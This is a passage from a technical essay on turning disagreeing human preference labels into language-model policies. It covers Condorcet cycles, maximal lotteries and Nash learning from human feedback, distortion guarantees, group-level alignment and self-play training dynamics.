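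Even if richer statistical models could absorb some of this inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should not treat all its causes alike. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But someone with no opinion gives the developer nothing to learn about their values. If many annotators have no opinion, a 60–40 split may not reflect two groups with opposing views, and giving B a 40% share would not represent anybody.

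Inconsistent ratings aren't good evidence of a taste for lotteries either, which is why Agranov and Ortoleva warned people that questions would be repeated. If an annotator scores a greeting at 10 one day and 100 another, that doesn't show that they want a mixed policy. People whose judgements of single responses are this unstable also seem unlikely to have firm views about whether B should appear 30% or 40% of the time.

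### Asking people to compare whole policies

A more direct test would ask people to choose between assistants, each represented by a set of responses to the same prompt. Participants would first compare responses A and B, as annotators do now. They would then compare three assistants: one that gave A ten times, one that gave B ten times, and one that gave each five times. Anyone who preferred both uniform sets to the mixed one would violate one-sided convexity, while anyone who preferred the mixed set to both uniform ones would violate the two-sided definition.

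The researchers would need to choose the sets carefully and state the underlying probabilities, because participants might otherwise judge an unrepresentative sample. Ten random draws from a 60–40 policy contain exactly six As only about 25% of the time. A dangerous response with a probability of 1% would be missing from about 90% of samples of ten.

Another test could distinguish expected utility from the pairwise-comparison extension. Participants would choose between b for certain and the earlier lottery of two-thirds a and one-third c, while the researchers replaced c with worse and worse responses. An expected-utility maximiser would eventually choose b, but someone following the extension would always choose the lottery.

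Researchers should ask participants each question more than once to estimate error rates, as Birnbaum did. They should also ask which assistant participants would want for a single reply, for a month of their own use, and for a service that answers many people. Giving participants their chosen assistant for some later requests would make the choice matter to them. If their answers changed with the setting, a developer could not use one preference over lotteries for every deployment.

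## How often does disagreement call for a mixed policy?

Labelling errors, ambiguous prompts, differences of taste and differences of values can all split annotators 60–40, and in most of these cases a developer has a better option than randomising. Someone who would welcome a lottery over two condolence messages, for example, probably wouldn't want one over two answers to 17 × 24. For supporters of maximal lotteries, the pattern of majorities matters more than the cause of the split, because their rule randomises only when no response beats all the others. So we also need to know how often no response does.

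### Why the cause of a split matters

Suppose exactly one of A and B is correct, neither is more likely at the outset, and each annotator independently picks the correct one 60% of the time. If 60 out of 100 pick A, the odds that A is correct are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. A policy that copied the 60–40 split would be wrong about 40% of the time. Randomising is still worse when the evidence is weaker. If five annotators split 3–2 in favour of A, A is correct with probability 60%, so always giving A is right 60% of the time, while a 60–40 lottery is right only 52% of the time. Real annotators can share a misconception, which makes the odds of 3,300 to 1 far too high, but this is a reason to check which answer is correct rather than to randomise between them.

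When a prompt is ambiguous, each reading has its own best response, and the user knows which reading they meant. The system can ask, state its assumption or cover both readings. If it has to guess, choosing the more common reading satisfies more users than choosing at random.

Differences of taste, such as whether an answer should be long or short, are mostly easy to fix. A user who gets too much detail can ask for less, and the system can remember that. A lottery between styles would do little harm, but it would have little benefit unless people enjoy variety.

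The case for randomising is strongest when people's values differ, because there may be no correct answer and always siding with the majority leaves the same people dissatisfied. But even some conflicts over values are badly suited to a lottery. Suppose 60% of people think a model should refuse a request and 40% think it should comply. If the model complies 40% of the time, a user who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting it to comply at least once, so for anyone willing to keep asking, the lottery is almost the same as always complying.

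### What role the annotators play

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have: extending the designer's judgement, providing evidence and exercising authority.

Some annotators extend the designer's judgement by applying the designer's standards to cases the designer has no time to consider. For example, OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning their 2022 model InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they screened prospective annotators for agreement with those preferences. In such cases, a split vote means that some annotators misjudged what the designer wanted, and the designer can overrule them.

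When annotators provide evidence, it may be about a fact, such as whether a statement is true. Coyne thinks a yes-or-no label based on the majority is usually enough for this. The evidence may also be about what the population believes or prefers. In that case the 60–40 split is the finding, and Coyne recommends keeping the percentage.

Annotators with authority are entitled to decide how the model should behave, like members of a small legislature. Coyne thinks this authority requires a random or representative group and a designer who has agreed to be bound by its decisions. He starts from majority rule but leaves open how the group should settle disagreements. He notes that outvoted annotators have more reason to accept majority rule if they vote on many issues and can expect to win some.

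Whatever role the annotators play, their disagreement doesn't by itself justify a mixed policy. A developer can't infer how often to give B from the fact that 40% of the population prefers it, and a legislature divided 60–40 normally passes one law. Justifying a lottery from a split vote requires a further premise, such as that each group deserves a share of the output. That premise makes sense if the annotators represent a population or have authority of their own, but not if they are all trying to identify the same correct answer or the same designer's wishes.

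Annotators may not know which role they have. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions did not make clear whose standards to use. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. Some may report their own view while others guess at company policy, and a split between them is weak evidence about anybody's values. He recommends dividing annotation into dimensions and choosing a role for each. For example, a developer might ask experts about accuracy and a representative sample about offensiveness.

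### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the causes of disagreement in two datasets made up mainly of real users' requests. (The lead author is not the Zhang who led the five-country study.) In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether they preferred one slightly or significantly, or considered them tied. In HelpSteer2, each of about 12,000 pairs had three to five annotators, who scored both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The difference between an annotator's two scores served as their preference. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with a lot of disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues put them back.

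"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" counts a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

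To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
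| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken outputs | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues found that response length was the most common cause of disagreement. Most disagreement wasn't a clash of values, and they emphasise that most of it wasn't noise either, since errors played a part in at most a quarter of the cases. Some prompts were also ambiguous. A typical one asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a type of database). One response described the server's virtues in the first person, while the other acted as the server and displayed a command prompt. Developers have little reason to randomise because people prefer shorter answers or read this request differently.

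Safety is the category closest to a conflict of values. Multiplying its 16% share by the 39% of pairs that diverged suggests that such conflicts affected roughly 6% of all pairs in MultiPref. The estimate is uncertain because the sample was small, the three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, and some disagreements about refusals fall into other categories. It also describes everyday requests, and the share should be much larger for religious or political questions.

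Ordinary reward models don't reliably show which pairs are contested. Zhang and colleagues trained one on annotators' combined judgements to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. The average gap between the predicted scores of the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Skywork, a publicly available Bradley–Terry reward model, gave the response it scored higher an 84% chance of being preferred when MultiPref annotators agreed, and 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie.

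Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response were better at separating contested pairs from agreed ones. Their AUROC was 0.16 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A developer could use such a model to find prompts that need attention, though someone would still have to work out whether the disagreement came from ambiguity, taste or values. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges tend to pick a clear winner even when people disagree, so benchmarks that use them can unfairly penalise systems that ask about an unclear prompt or refuse an unsafe one.

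### When cycles rule out a single winner

If there are no ties, NLHF gives a mixed policy exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and a reward model can agree with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves both results and examines how likely each condition is to hold.

We can look for cycles by checking only groups of three responses. Suppose there is a longer cycle in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and so on back to y₁. If y₃ beats y₁, those three responses form a cycle. Otherwise y₁ beats y₃, so we can drop y₂ and get a shorter cycle. Repeating this eventually leaves a cycle of three.

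Finding a cycle doesn't establish that the NLHF solution is mixed, because a cycle can exist alongside a Condorcet winner, as it did when the compromise d was added to the three-group profile.

With three responses, cycles are fairly rare even if we know nothing about people's opinions and so treat every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings as equally likely. In the paper's simulation, about 6% of these divisions produced a cycle, and *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact figure for a large population as one in 16.

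The paper reaches a very different conclusion when there are many responses. Its main results use the Luce model, in which each response y has a positive weight λ(y). Each annotator independently ranks the responses by drawing a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture.

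Now fix the number of annotators at m, with m at least 3, and let the number of responses n grow while the weights stay between two positive limits. The probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three annotators the exponent is −1/2, so having 100 times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper concludes that NLHF will usually produce a mixed policy and so preserve minority preferences.

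### Cycles that come from small panels

This conclusion depends heavily on keeping the number of annotators fixed. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly chosen person ranks y above z is

λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(z))

which is the Bradley–Terry model with r(y) = ln λ(y). In a large enough population, a majority therefore prefers whichever response has the higher weight. There can be no cycles, and if one response has the highest weight, it is the Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of the population.

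Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. The majority of a randomly chosen panel of three will favour B 35% of the time, while for a panel of 101 this falls to about 2%. With thousands of responses, many of them almost equally popular, a small panel will get some majorities wrong, and a few wrong majorities are enough to create a cycle. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) points out that small samples of voters often show cycles even when the population they come from has none.

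The theorem is still relevant to developers, who usually have only a few labels for each prompt. But if the population has a clear favourite and the panel's cycle is an accident of sampling, the resulting mixed policy spreads probability among responses because the developer asked too few people, and this doesn't protect a minority.

Cycles also become more likely when contests are close. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that if voters choose their rankings at random and every contest ends almost in a tie, the chance that one of k options beats all the rest is about k/2^(k−1). That is 75% for three options, 31% for five and 2% for ten, the same as if a separate coin toss settled each contest. Such near-ties seem likely among a model's many good answers to a routine question. But if no majority is larger than 51%, any single response loses to its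 strongest rival by at most 2 percentage points, so randomising gains very little by the standard that maximal lotteries use.

### How often real majorities form cycles

People's preferences are rarely independent. Suppose people disagree only about length, and each prefers responses closer to their own ideal. If five people's ideals are 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 words, a 200-word response beats one of any other length by majority vote. The three people whose ideals are 200 or more prefer it to any shorter response, and the three whose ideals are 200 or less prefer it to any longer one. By the same argument, the middle ideal is the Condorcet winner for any odd number of people. So disagreement about length, the most common kind in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, wouldn't cause cycles on its own. When people also disagree about format or tone, a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed.

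Elections show the effect of shared structure on a large scale. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. A cycle left no Condorcet winner in only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, and that cycle disappeared when the researchers reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. They also resampled each survey's respondents 10,000 times, and in 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections no resample had such a cycle. They suggest that a few political dividing lines, or even a single one, shape people's preferences enough to prevent cycles.

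Recorded ballots give similar results. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in 99.6% of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections they examined. But in 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service, the figure was only 74%. The polls with a winner averaged just 33 ballots, with nine options.

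Some kinds of question produce winners much less often. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) defines elections broadly, including Formula 1 races and rankings of cities. One option beat every other in 86% of its elections overall, but in only 37% of the city rankings. Ties explain part of this difference, since another 28% of the city rankings had an option that tied at least once but never lost.

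*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies which concluded that cycles are probably not widespread. The number of options also affects how often a Condorcet winner exists. The paper cites simulations with 15 voters who prefer options close to their own position, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% with 50.

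Choosing between AI responses resembles elections in some ways and the internet polls in others. People's preferences are surely correlated, since nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. But a model can produce far more responses than any ballot has candidates, and few annotators see each one. The election figures are therefore good evidence against treating rankings as random, but we can't infer from them how often a large population would fail to agree on a best response.

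### Reward models with a cyclic part

Some researchers have built preference models that can represent cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second term to the usual difference in scores:

s(y, z) = r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z)

Here s(y, z) is the log-odds that people prefer y to z. The first part, r(y) − r(z), is transitive, and the second, c(y, z), is cyclic.

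The three-group profile illustrates this split. The log-odds are 0.62 for a over b, 1.10 for b over c and 0.41 for c over a. Score differences sum to zero around the cycle, so the total of 2.12 comes entirely from the cyclic part, or 0.71 per comparison when divided evenly. The remaining transitive scores are about 0.07 for a, 0.16 for b and −0.23 for c. In this invented population, the cyclic part is larger than any gap between the scores.

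Huang and colleagues tested whether their model could learn cycles by constructing them from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt on several qualities. The model learned these artificial cycles, but that doesn't show how often cycles occur naturally, and the researchers didn't measure how large the cyclic part of real people's preferences is.

They also trained preference models on a standard dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of several responses. Adding the cyclic part raised average accuracy from 55.9% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 57.6% with the small language model Gemma-2B, and from 70.1% to 71.0% with Llama-3.1-8B. These gains may not come from cycles. The cyclic part should average to zero across responses, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it didn't, so it may also have picked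 up some of the transitive preferences. They then used these preference models to train policies, and GPT models judged the results.

There seems to be almost no direct evidence on majority cycles among people who judge AI responses. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 can't provide it, because they record comparisons between two responses and a cycle needs at least three. A proper study would have a large group of people compare every pair in the same set of responses, on prompts ranging from factual questions to contested moral ones. Meanwhile, a developer whose NLHF solution is mixed could use Barbaro and Kurella's method to resample the annotators. If the cycle often disappears in the resamples, the labels give little reason to think that the population has one.

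## What pairwise labels reveal about welfare

A response that wins every majority comparison may not have the highest average utility, because majorities depend on how many people prefer each response, while average utility also depends on how strong their preferences are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so one person's repeated choices would show how strongly they feel. A developer who pools single labels from many people loses most of this information.

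### The same win rate from different populations

Suppose 70% of people gain 1 unit of utility from getting y instead of y′, and the other 30% lose 3 units. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, the larger group picks y 73.1% of the time and the smaller group 4.7%. Overall, y wins 52.6% of comparisons (0.7 × 73.1 + 0.3 × 4.7). But average utility is 0.2 lower with y than with y′ (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2).

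A population in which everyone gains about 0.1 from y would also choose y 52.6% of the time, and for that population y is the better response. If each annotator contributes one anonymous label, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations.

The logistic function causes this. A loss of 3 is three times as large as a gain of 1, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from 50% (45 points against 23). Larger losses barely move it further, so even if the minority lost 300 units, y would still win 51.2% of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that only a linear relation between utility gaps and choice probabilities would avoid this problem, because averaging the probabilities would then average the gaps.

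### Mixing as insurance

A developer who can't tell which response has the higher average utility can limit the loss from a wrong guess by giving each response some of the time. This argument for mixing doesn't assume that users like lotteries or that groups deserve shares of the output.

To see how much the insurance is worth, let utilities run from 0 to 1, and let each person pick x over y with probability

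σ(η · (u(x) − u(y)))

where the inverse temperature η measures how closely choices follow utility. At η = 4.6, someone picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time.

Suppose 19% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. Comparisons then split almost exactly 50–50, but A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.081. If we swapped the names of the two responses, the labels would look the same. A developer who always gives A therefore gets the best possible average in the original case but only 43% of it in the swapped case. An even lottery between A and B gets 71% in both.

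The benefit of randomising shrinks quickly as the split between A and B moves away from a tie. If A wins 60% of comparisons, always giving A guarantees at least 88% of the best average utility at this value of η. Giving B about 10% of the time raises the guarantee to just under 90%.

The advantage of randomising also shrinks as the number of tied responses grows. Suppose there are ten responses, and the 19% value one of them at 1 while everyone else values the other nine at 0.1. All comparisons are again nearly even, so the developer can't identify the special response. Randomising evenly over all ten guarantees 48% of the best average, only slightly more than the 43% from picking one. For many prompts, a language model can produce far more than ten acceptable answers.

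Insurance also appeals only to someone who worries about the worst case. A developer who assigns probabilities to the two possible populations can calculate each response's expected average utility and always give the response with the higher value. No lottery between the two responses can have a higher expected average utility than that.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a rule can lose because pairwise labels don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. They define a rule's distortion as the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves, given unlimited comparisons. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best policy, while one with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of the best average utility.

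They assume the choice model above, with the same η for everyone but any distribution of utilities between 0 and 1. Their central quantity is

κ(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below κ(η). Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this value. The Borda winner, which standard reward fitting favours, has a distortion of at most κ(η)², and for large η its worst case is at least about η.

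| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries, the lowest possible | Upper limit for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Noisier choices give better guarantees because they reveal more about how strong people's preferences are. Someone who barely prefers A will pick B almost half the time, so weak preferences have little effect on the win rate. As η grows, even people with weak preferences choose consistently, and the labels carry less information about intensity. In the older theory, where people always choose the response they prefer, Borda and every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner have unbounded distortion.

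The lower limit comes from populations like the one in the insurance example, where every comparison is a tie but one response is κ(η) times as good as the rest. The proof that maximal lotteries match it fits in a few lines. Between gaps of 0 and 1, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope η/4, and above the straight line joining its endpoints, which has slope σ(η) − 1/2. Call these slopes s and t. Writing U for average utility, it follows that for any two responses

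P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ s · U(x) − t · U(y)

A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against every response, including the one with the highest average utility. If x is the lottery and y is that response, the left side is at least zero. The highest average utility is therefore at most s/t = κ(η) times the lottery's average utility.

The Borda winner may lose to the best response in a direct comparison. We know only that it does at least as well as the best response against a randomly drawn alternative. The proof for Borda therefore has to use the inequality twice, which gives the square.

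This result supports mixing only when there is no Condorcet winner, since otherwise the maximal lottery is a single response. A complete tie has no Condorcet winner, but every policy is then a maximal lottery, including those that always give the same response, so the guarantee doesn't require the developer to randomise.

### When the policy must stay near a reference model

Developers usually limit how far training can move a policy from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues represent this limit as a cap on the KL divergence between the two, and compare each method with the best policy under the same cap. NLHF's guarantee of κ(η) still holds for every reference model, every cap and every way of sampling comparisons. Almost the same proof works, because the best policy under the cap is one of the opponents in the NLHF game. The guarantee also holds with the usual KL penalty, provided the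 trained policy is compared only with policies that are no further from the reference model than it is.

RLHF can do much worse under a cap. In a version of their example with three responses and η = 4.6, 96.5% of people value z at 1, x at 0.22 and y at 0, while the other 3.5% value y at 1 and both x and z at 0. Almost every comparison in the dataset includes z. Against z, y wins 4.4% of the time and x wins 4.3%, so y gets a slightly higher reward than x.

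This would do no harm if the policy could give z. But suppose the reference model almost never gives z, and the cap prevents training from raising its probability much. In practice, the choice is then between x and y, and RLHF shifts probability to y, although x's average utility is six times as high. People who compare x and y directly prefer x 71% of the time, but the dataset contains too few of these comparisons to affect the fit. NLHF would use that 71% and favour x.

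The loss in this construction grows exponentially with η, reaching a factor of about 600 at η = 10. If the developer also chooses the two responses in each pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. The same results apply to DPO, which Gölz and colleagues show is equivalent to RLHF in their setting.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the distribution of responses that annotators compare and the reference model's own distribution. Developers often sample these responses from a model close to the reference, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions are the same.

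### From the worst case to typical prompts

A distortion of 2.3 limits the loss to a little over half of the available utility for every population the model allows, including ones built to make the rule fail. The typical loss could be anywhere below that limit. If the assumptions hold for every prompt, the limit also applies to total utility across prompts.

A rule with a better worst case can still do worse on a given prompt. In the three-group profile with evenly spaced values, the Borda winner b has the highest average utility, 0.55, while the maximal lottery averages 0.50.

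The ratio also depends on what counts as zero. In the insurance example, A is worth about 2.3 times as much as B on average. If we let 0 stand for a much worse response, without changing anyone's preferences, the old values from 0 to 1 become 0.5 to 1. The averages are then 0.595 for A and 0.54 for B, so the actual ratio improves to 1.1. But the gaps between values are half as large, so η must double to 9.2 to produce the same choices, and the guaranteed ratio worsens from 2.3 to 4.6.

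The assumption that everyone has the same η may be the weakest part of the theory. It implies that people who choose inconsistently care less. But some annotators choose inconsistently because they are careless or find the task confusing, and a developer who interprets this as indifference will give their interests too little weight.

### Guarantees for groups of users

A policy with a good population average can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the theory to systems that know something about their users and can give different lotteries to different people. Its method, GLHF, takes a list of groups fixed in advance, such as age bands and levels of expertise, and achieves a distortion approaching κ(η) for every group at once, measured against the best single lottery for each group.

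Groups can overlap, so the developer can't just solve a separate NLHF problem for each one. A user who is both young and an expert, for example, belongs to two groups but can receive only one lottery. Solving a separate problem for every combination of memberships could require about a million problems for 20 groups. GLHF keeps a lottery for each group, combines those that apply to the current user, and updates them after that user makes one comparison. No fixed lottery then has more than a small expected margin over the trained policy within any group, and the inequality from the previous proof turns this into a guarantee on average utility. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, although small groups need a larger total sample.

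Distortion can be much lower than the worst case when group membership is informative about preferences. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL cap permits always giving it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If the developer can learn nothing about preferences from membership, κ(η) remains the best possible guarantee.

The two experiments give some idea of actual losses. One used ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees, and the other used ratings that an AI model, playing 16 personas, gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Brodkey and colleagues converted the ratings into simulated comparisons and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The table shows the distortion for whichever group did worst, averaged over many runs.

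| Policy | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, NLHF raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups, so an even lottery did better for the worst-off group. These runs assumed that people always choose the option they rate higher, a case for which the theory gives no guarantee. With noisier choices at η = 4, GLHF's figures were 1.09 and 1.06, far below the theoretical limit of about 2.07. The tests are narrow, covering only four coffees and one science question, and neither involves a serious conflict of values.

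### Keeping a single reward

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the ranking by average utility without using lotteries or information about users. They first show that standard fitting weights people unequally. In a model where utilities are weighted sums of features and the differences in features follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's utilities, and each person's weight depends on how variable their choices are. A choice made with 50% probability has a variance of 0.25, compared with about 0.01 for one made with 99% probability, so people with the strongest preferences get the least weight.

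The sign estimator changes only the loss function. It fits scores that put the chosen response ahead in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the gap. This works if people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, because a response then wins more than half of its comparisons against another exactly when its average utility is higher. For example, suppose half of the population gains 3 from y and the other half loses 1. The average gain is 1, and y wins 61% of comparisons. If the average gain were zero, one half would gain as much as the other lost, and y would win exactly 50%.

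This assumption removes much of the disagreement between averaging and maximal lotteries. If every majority agrees with average utility, there can be no cycles, and the response with the highest average is the Condorcet winner. Ties aside, both methods would then always choose that response.

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses from a public dataset, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person would be to prefer one response to the other. The estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° with standard fitting to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about 12% to 8%, even though the simulated population did not meet the symmetry assumption. It also beat a method that sorts people into two, three or five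 groups, although that method knew which labels came from the same person. They did not test the estimator with real annotators.

The symmetry assumption fails in this section's first example, where a large group gains a little and a small group loses a lot. The sign estimator would choose y there, as standard fitting does. A Condorcet cycle in the population would show that the assumption is false, but it can't be tested with labels on a single pair. The assumption seems least plausible when a response seriously harms or offends a minority, which is when the strength of preferences matters most.

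The estimator also usually needs more data than standard fitting does. Its guaranteed error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error can take eight times as many comparisons. The loss is hard to minimise exactly, and the usual convex substitutes would bring back the bias, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation of it.

### Asking for more than one label

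Someone who wants to reward balance between people needs to know more than the average value of each response. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare favours the first. Half of the people prefer each response, by the same amount, so comparisons split 50–50. The split would be the same if the two responses swapped values, so one comparison per person can't show which response an egalitarian should choose.

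A second comparison by the same person helps because it shows how often their answers match, which differs between the two populations that both choose y 52.6% of the time. If each person compares y and y′ twice, with independent errors, the two answers match about 50% of the time when everyone gains about 0.1 from y over y′. They match about 70% of the time when 70% of people gain 1 and 30% lose 3. In practice, people may remember their first answer, so the developer would need to use different pairs that test the same preference.

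*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, and so to optimise egalitarian objectives as well as average utility. One comparison per person is enough to optimise average utility alone. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results because, under the model, everyone's weight vector has the same magnitude, which rules out populations where some people care more than others about everything.

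*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that pairwise comparisons can't identify correlations between people's utilities for different responses, such as whether people who like one also tend to like another, but best-of-three choices can. The earlier discussion of proportional shares described two populations with identical pairwise win rates, where x was the favourite of one third of people in one and two thirds in the other. Asking everyone to choose their favourite of x, y and z would distinguish the two populations.

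A developer could also record how long people take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences tend to produce faster choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this relationship to recover the population's average preference from anonymous labels, without asking extra questions. Standard datasets don't yet include response times. Long texts and interruptions also slow people down, so the developer would have to separate these delays from indecision.

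None of these methods helps much if annotators must choose when they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether a split reflects lasting differences between people, answers such as "no preference" that the forced choice hides, or both. Letting annotators report a tie would help separate these cases. It would also help developers recognise when there is nothing to insure against in a 50–50 split because most people don't mind which response they get.

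## Does training produce and keep the intended mixture?

A developer who has chosen a lottery over responses still has to train a model to follow it. With some training methods, the model's probabilities cycle around the intended ones without converging. Even if training produces the right probabilities, later changes to how the model samples its output can alter them.

### Training by self-play

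Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) introduced NLHF in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. It replaces the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first of two responses to a prompt. They suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then training it on people's labels. Because the preference model judges pairs, it can represent the cycle in the three-group profile. With unlimited data, its estimate for a pair, unlike Borda scores, would not depend on which responses the developer sampled most often. With limited data, it can still be wrong about pairs unlike those in its training set.

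The next step trains the policy against this model. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed self-play preference optimisation (SPO). The current policy writes several responses, the preference model compares them, and each response's share of wins becomes its reward. In its simplest form, the update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

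where P(y ≻ π_t) is the chance that a person prefers y to a response drawn from the current policy, and η is the step size. This is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that improve the payoff while charging for distance from the current policy. The NLHF game has two players, but it is symmetric, so two copies of a policy that start out identical would make identical updates. One copy is therefore enough.

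### Why the policy can circle its target

Suppose SPO starts by giving a, b and c equal probability in the three-group profile. Against this policy, a wins 51.7% of comparisons, b 53.3% and c 45%, so b grows fastest. As b becomes common, a does better, because 65% of people prefer it to b. Once a is common, c does better, and then b again. With very small steps, the policy circles the maximal lottery of 50% a, 20% b and 30% c. The probability of a swings between about 32% and 68%, and the probability of b between about 8% and 37%.

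The policy never gets closer to the lottery. We can measure the distance by the KL divergence of the policy π_t from the lottery p*, which each update changes by

ln( Σ_y π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) ) − η/2

The η/2 appears because p* ties with every policy in this example. A policy wins half the time against itself, so the average of P(y ≻ π_t) under π_t is 1/2. Because the exponential function is convex, the logarithm above is at least η/2. The distance therefore never shrinks, and it grows unless every response has the same win rate against π_t.

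The average of the policies comes much closer to the maximal lottery. After a full circuit, each probability is roughly back where it began. The updates have multiplied each response's probability by the exponential of η times its summed win rates, so those sums must be roughly equal across responses. The average policy therefore nearly ties with every response, and only the maximal lottery ties with all three exactly.

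Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that the average approaches the equilibrium. With n responses and step size η, a standard bound for this update is that no response beats the average of T policies with probability above 1/2 + ln(n)/(ηT) + η/8. With three responses, a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, this limit is about 52.3%.

This average is awkward to use with a large model, because the developer would have to store many versions and pick one at random for each request, or train a new model to imitate the mixture. Averaging the networks' parameters takes fewer resources but doesn't generally average their output probabilities. The practical version of SPO returns the single policy that did best on validation data, which may be any point on the circle.

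In one SPO experiment, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane under a cyclic preference, in which each direction lost to the directions just ahead of it. The ideal policy would spread the robot's final positions evenly around a circle. The robot covered the circle only over the course of training, as its policy moved from one direction to the next. In a simpler test with three groups of people and three options, SPO came very close to the exact lottery for a range of group sizes, while training on a learned reward usually ended with all the probability on one option.

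### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty of strength τ, the equilibrium satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*) / τ)

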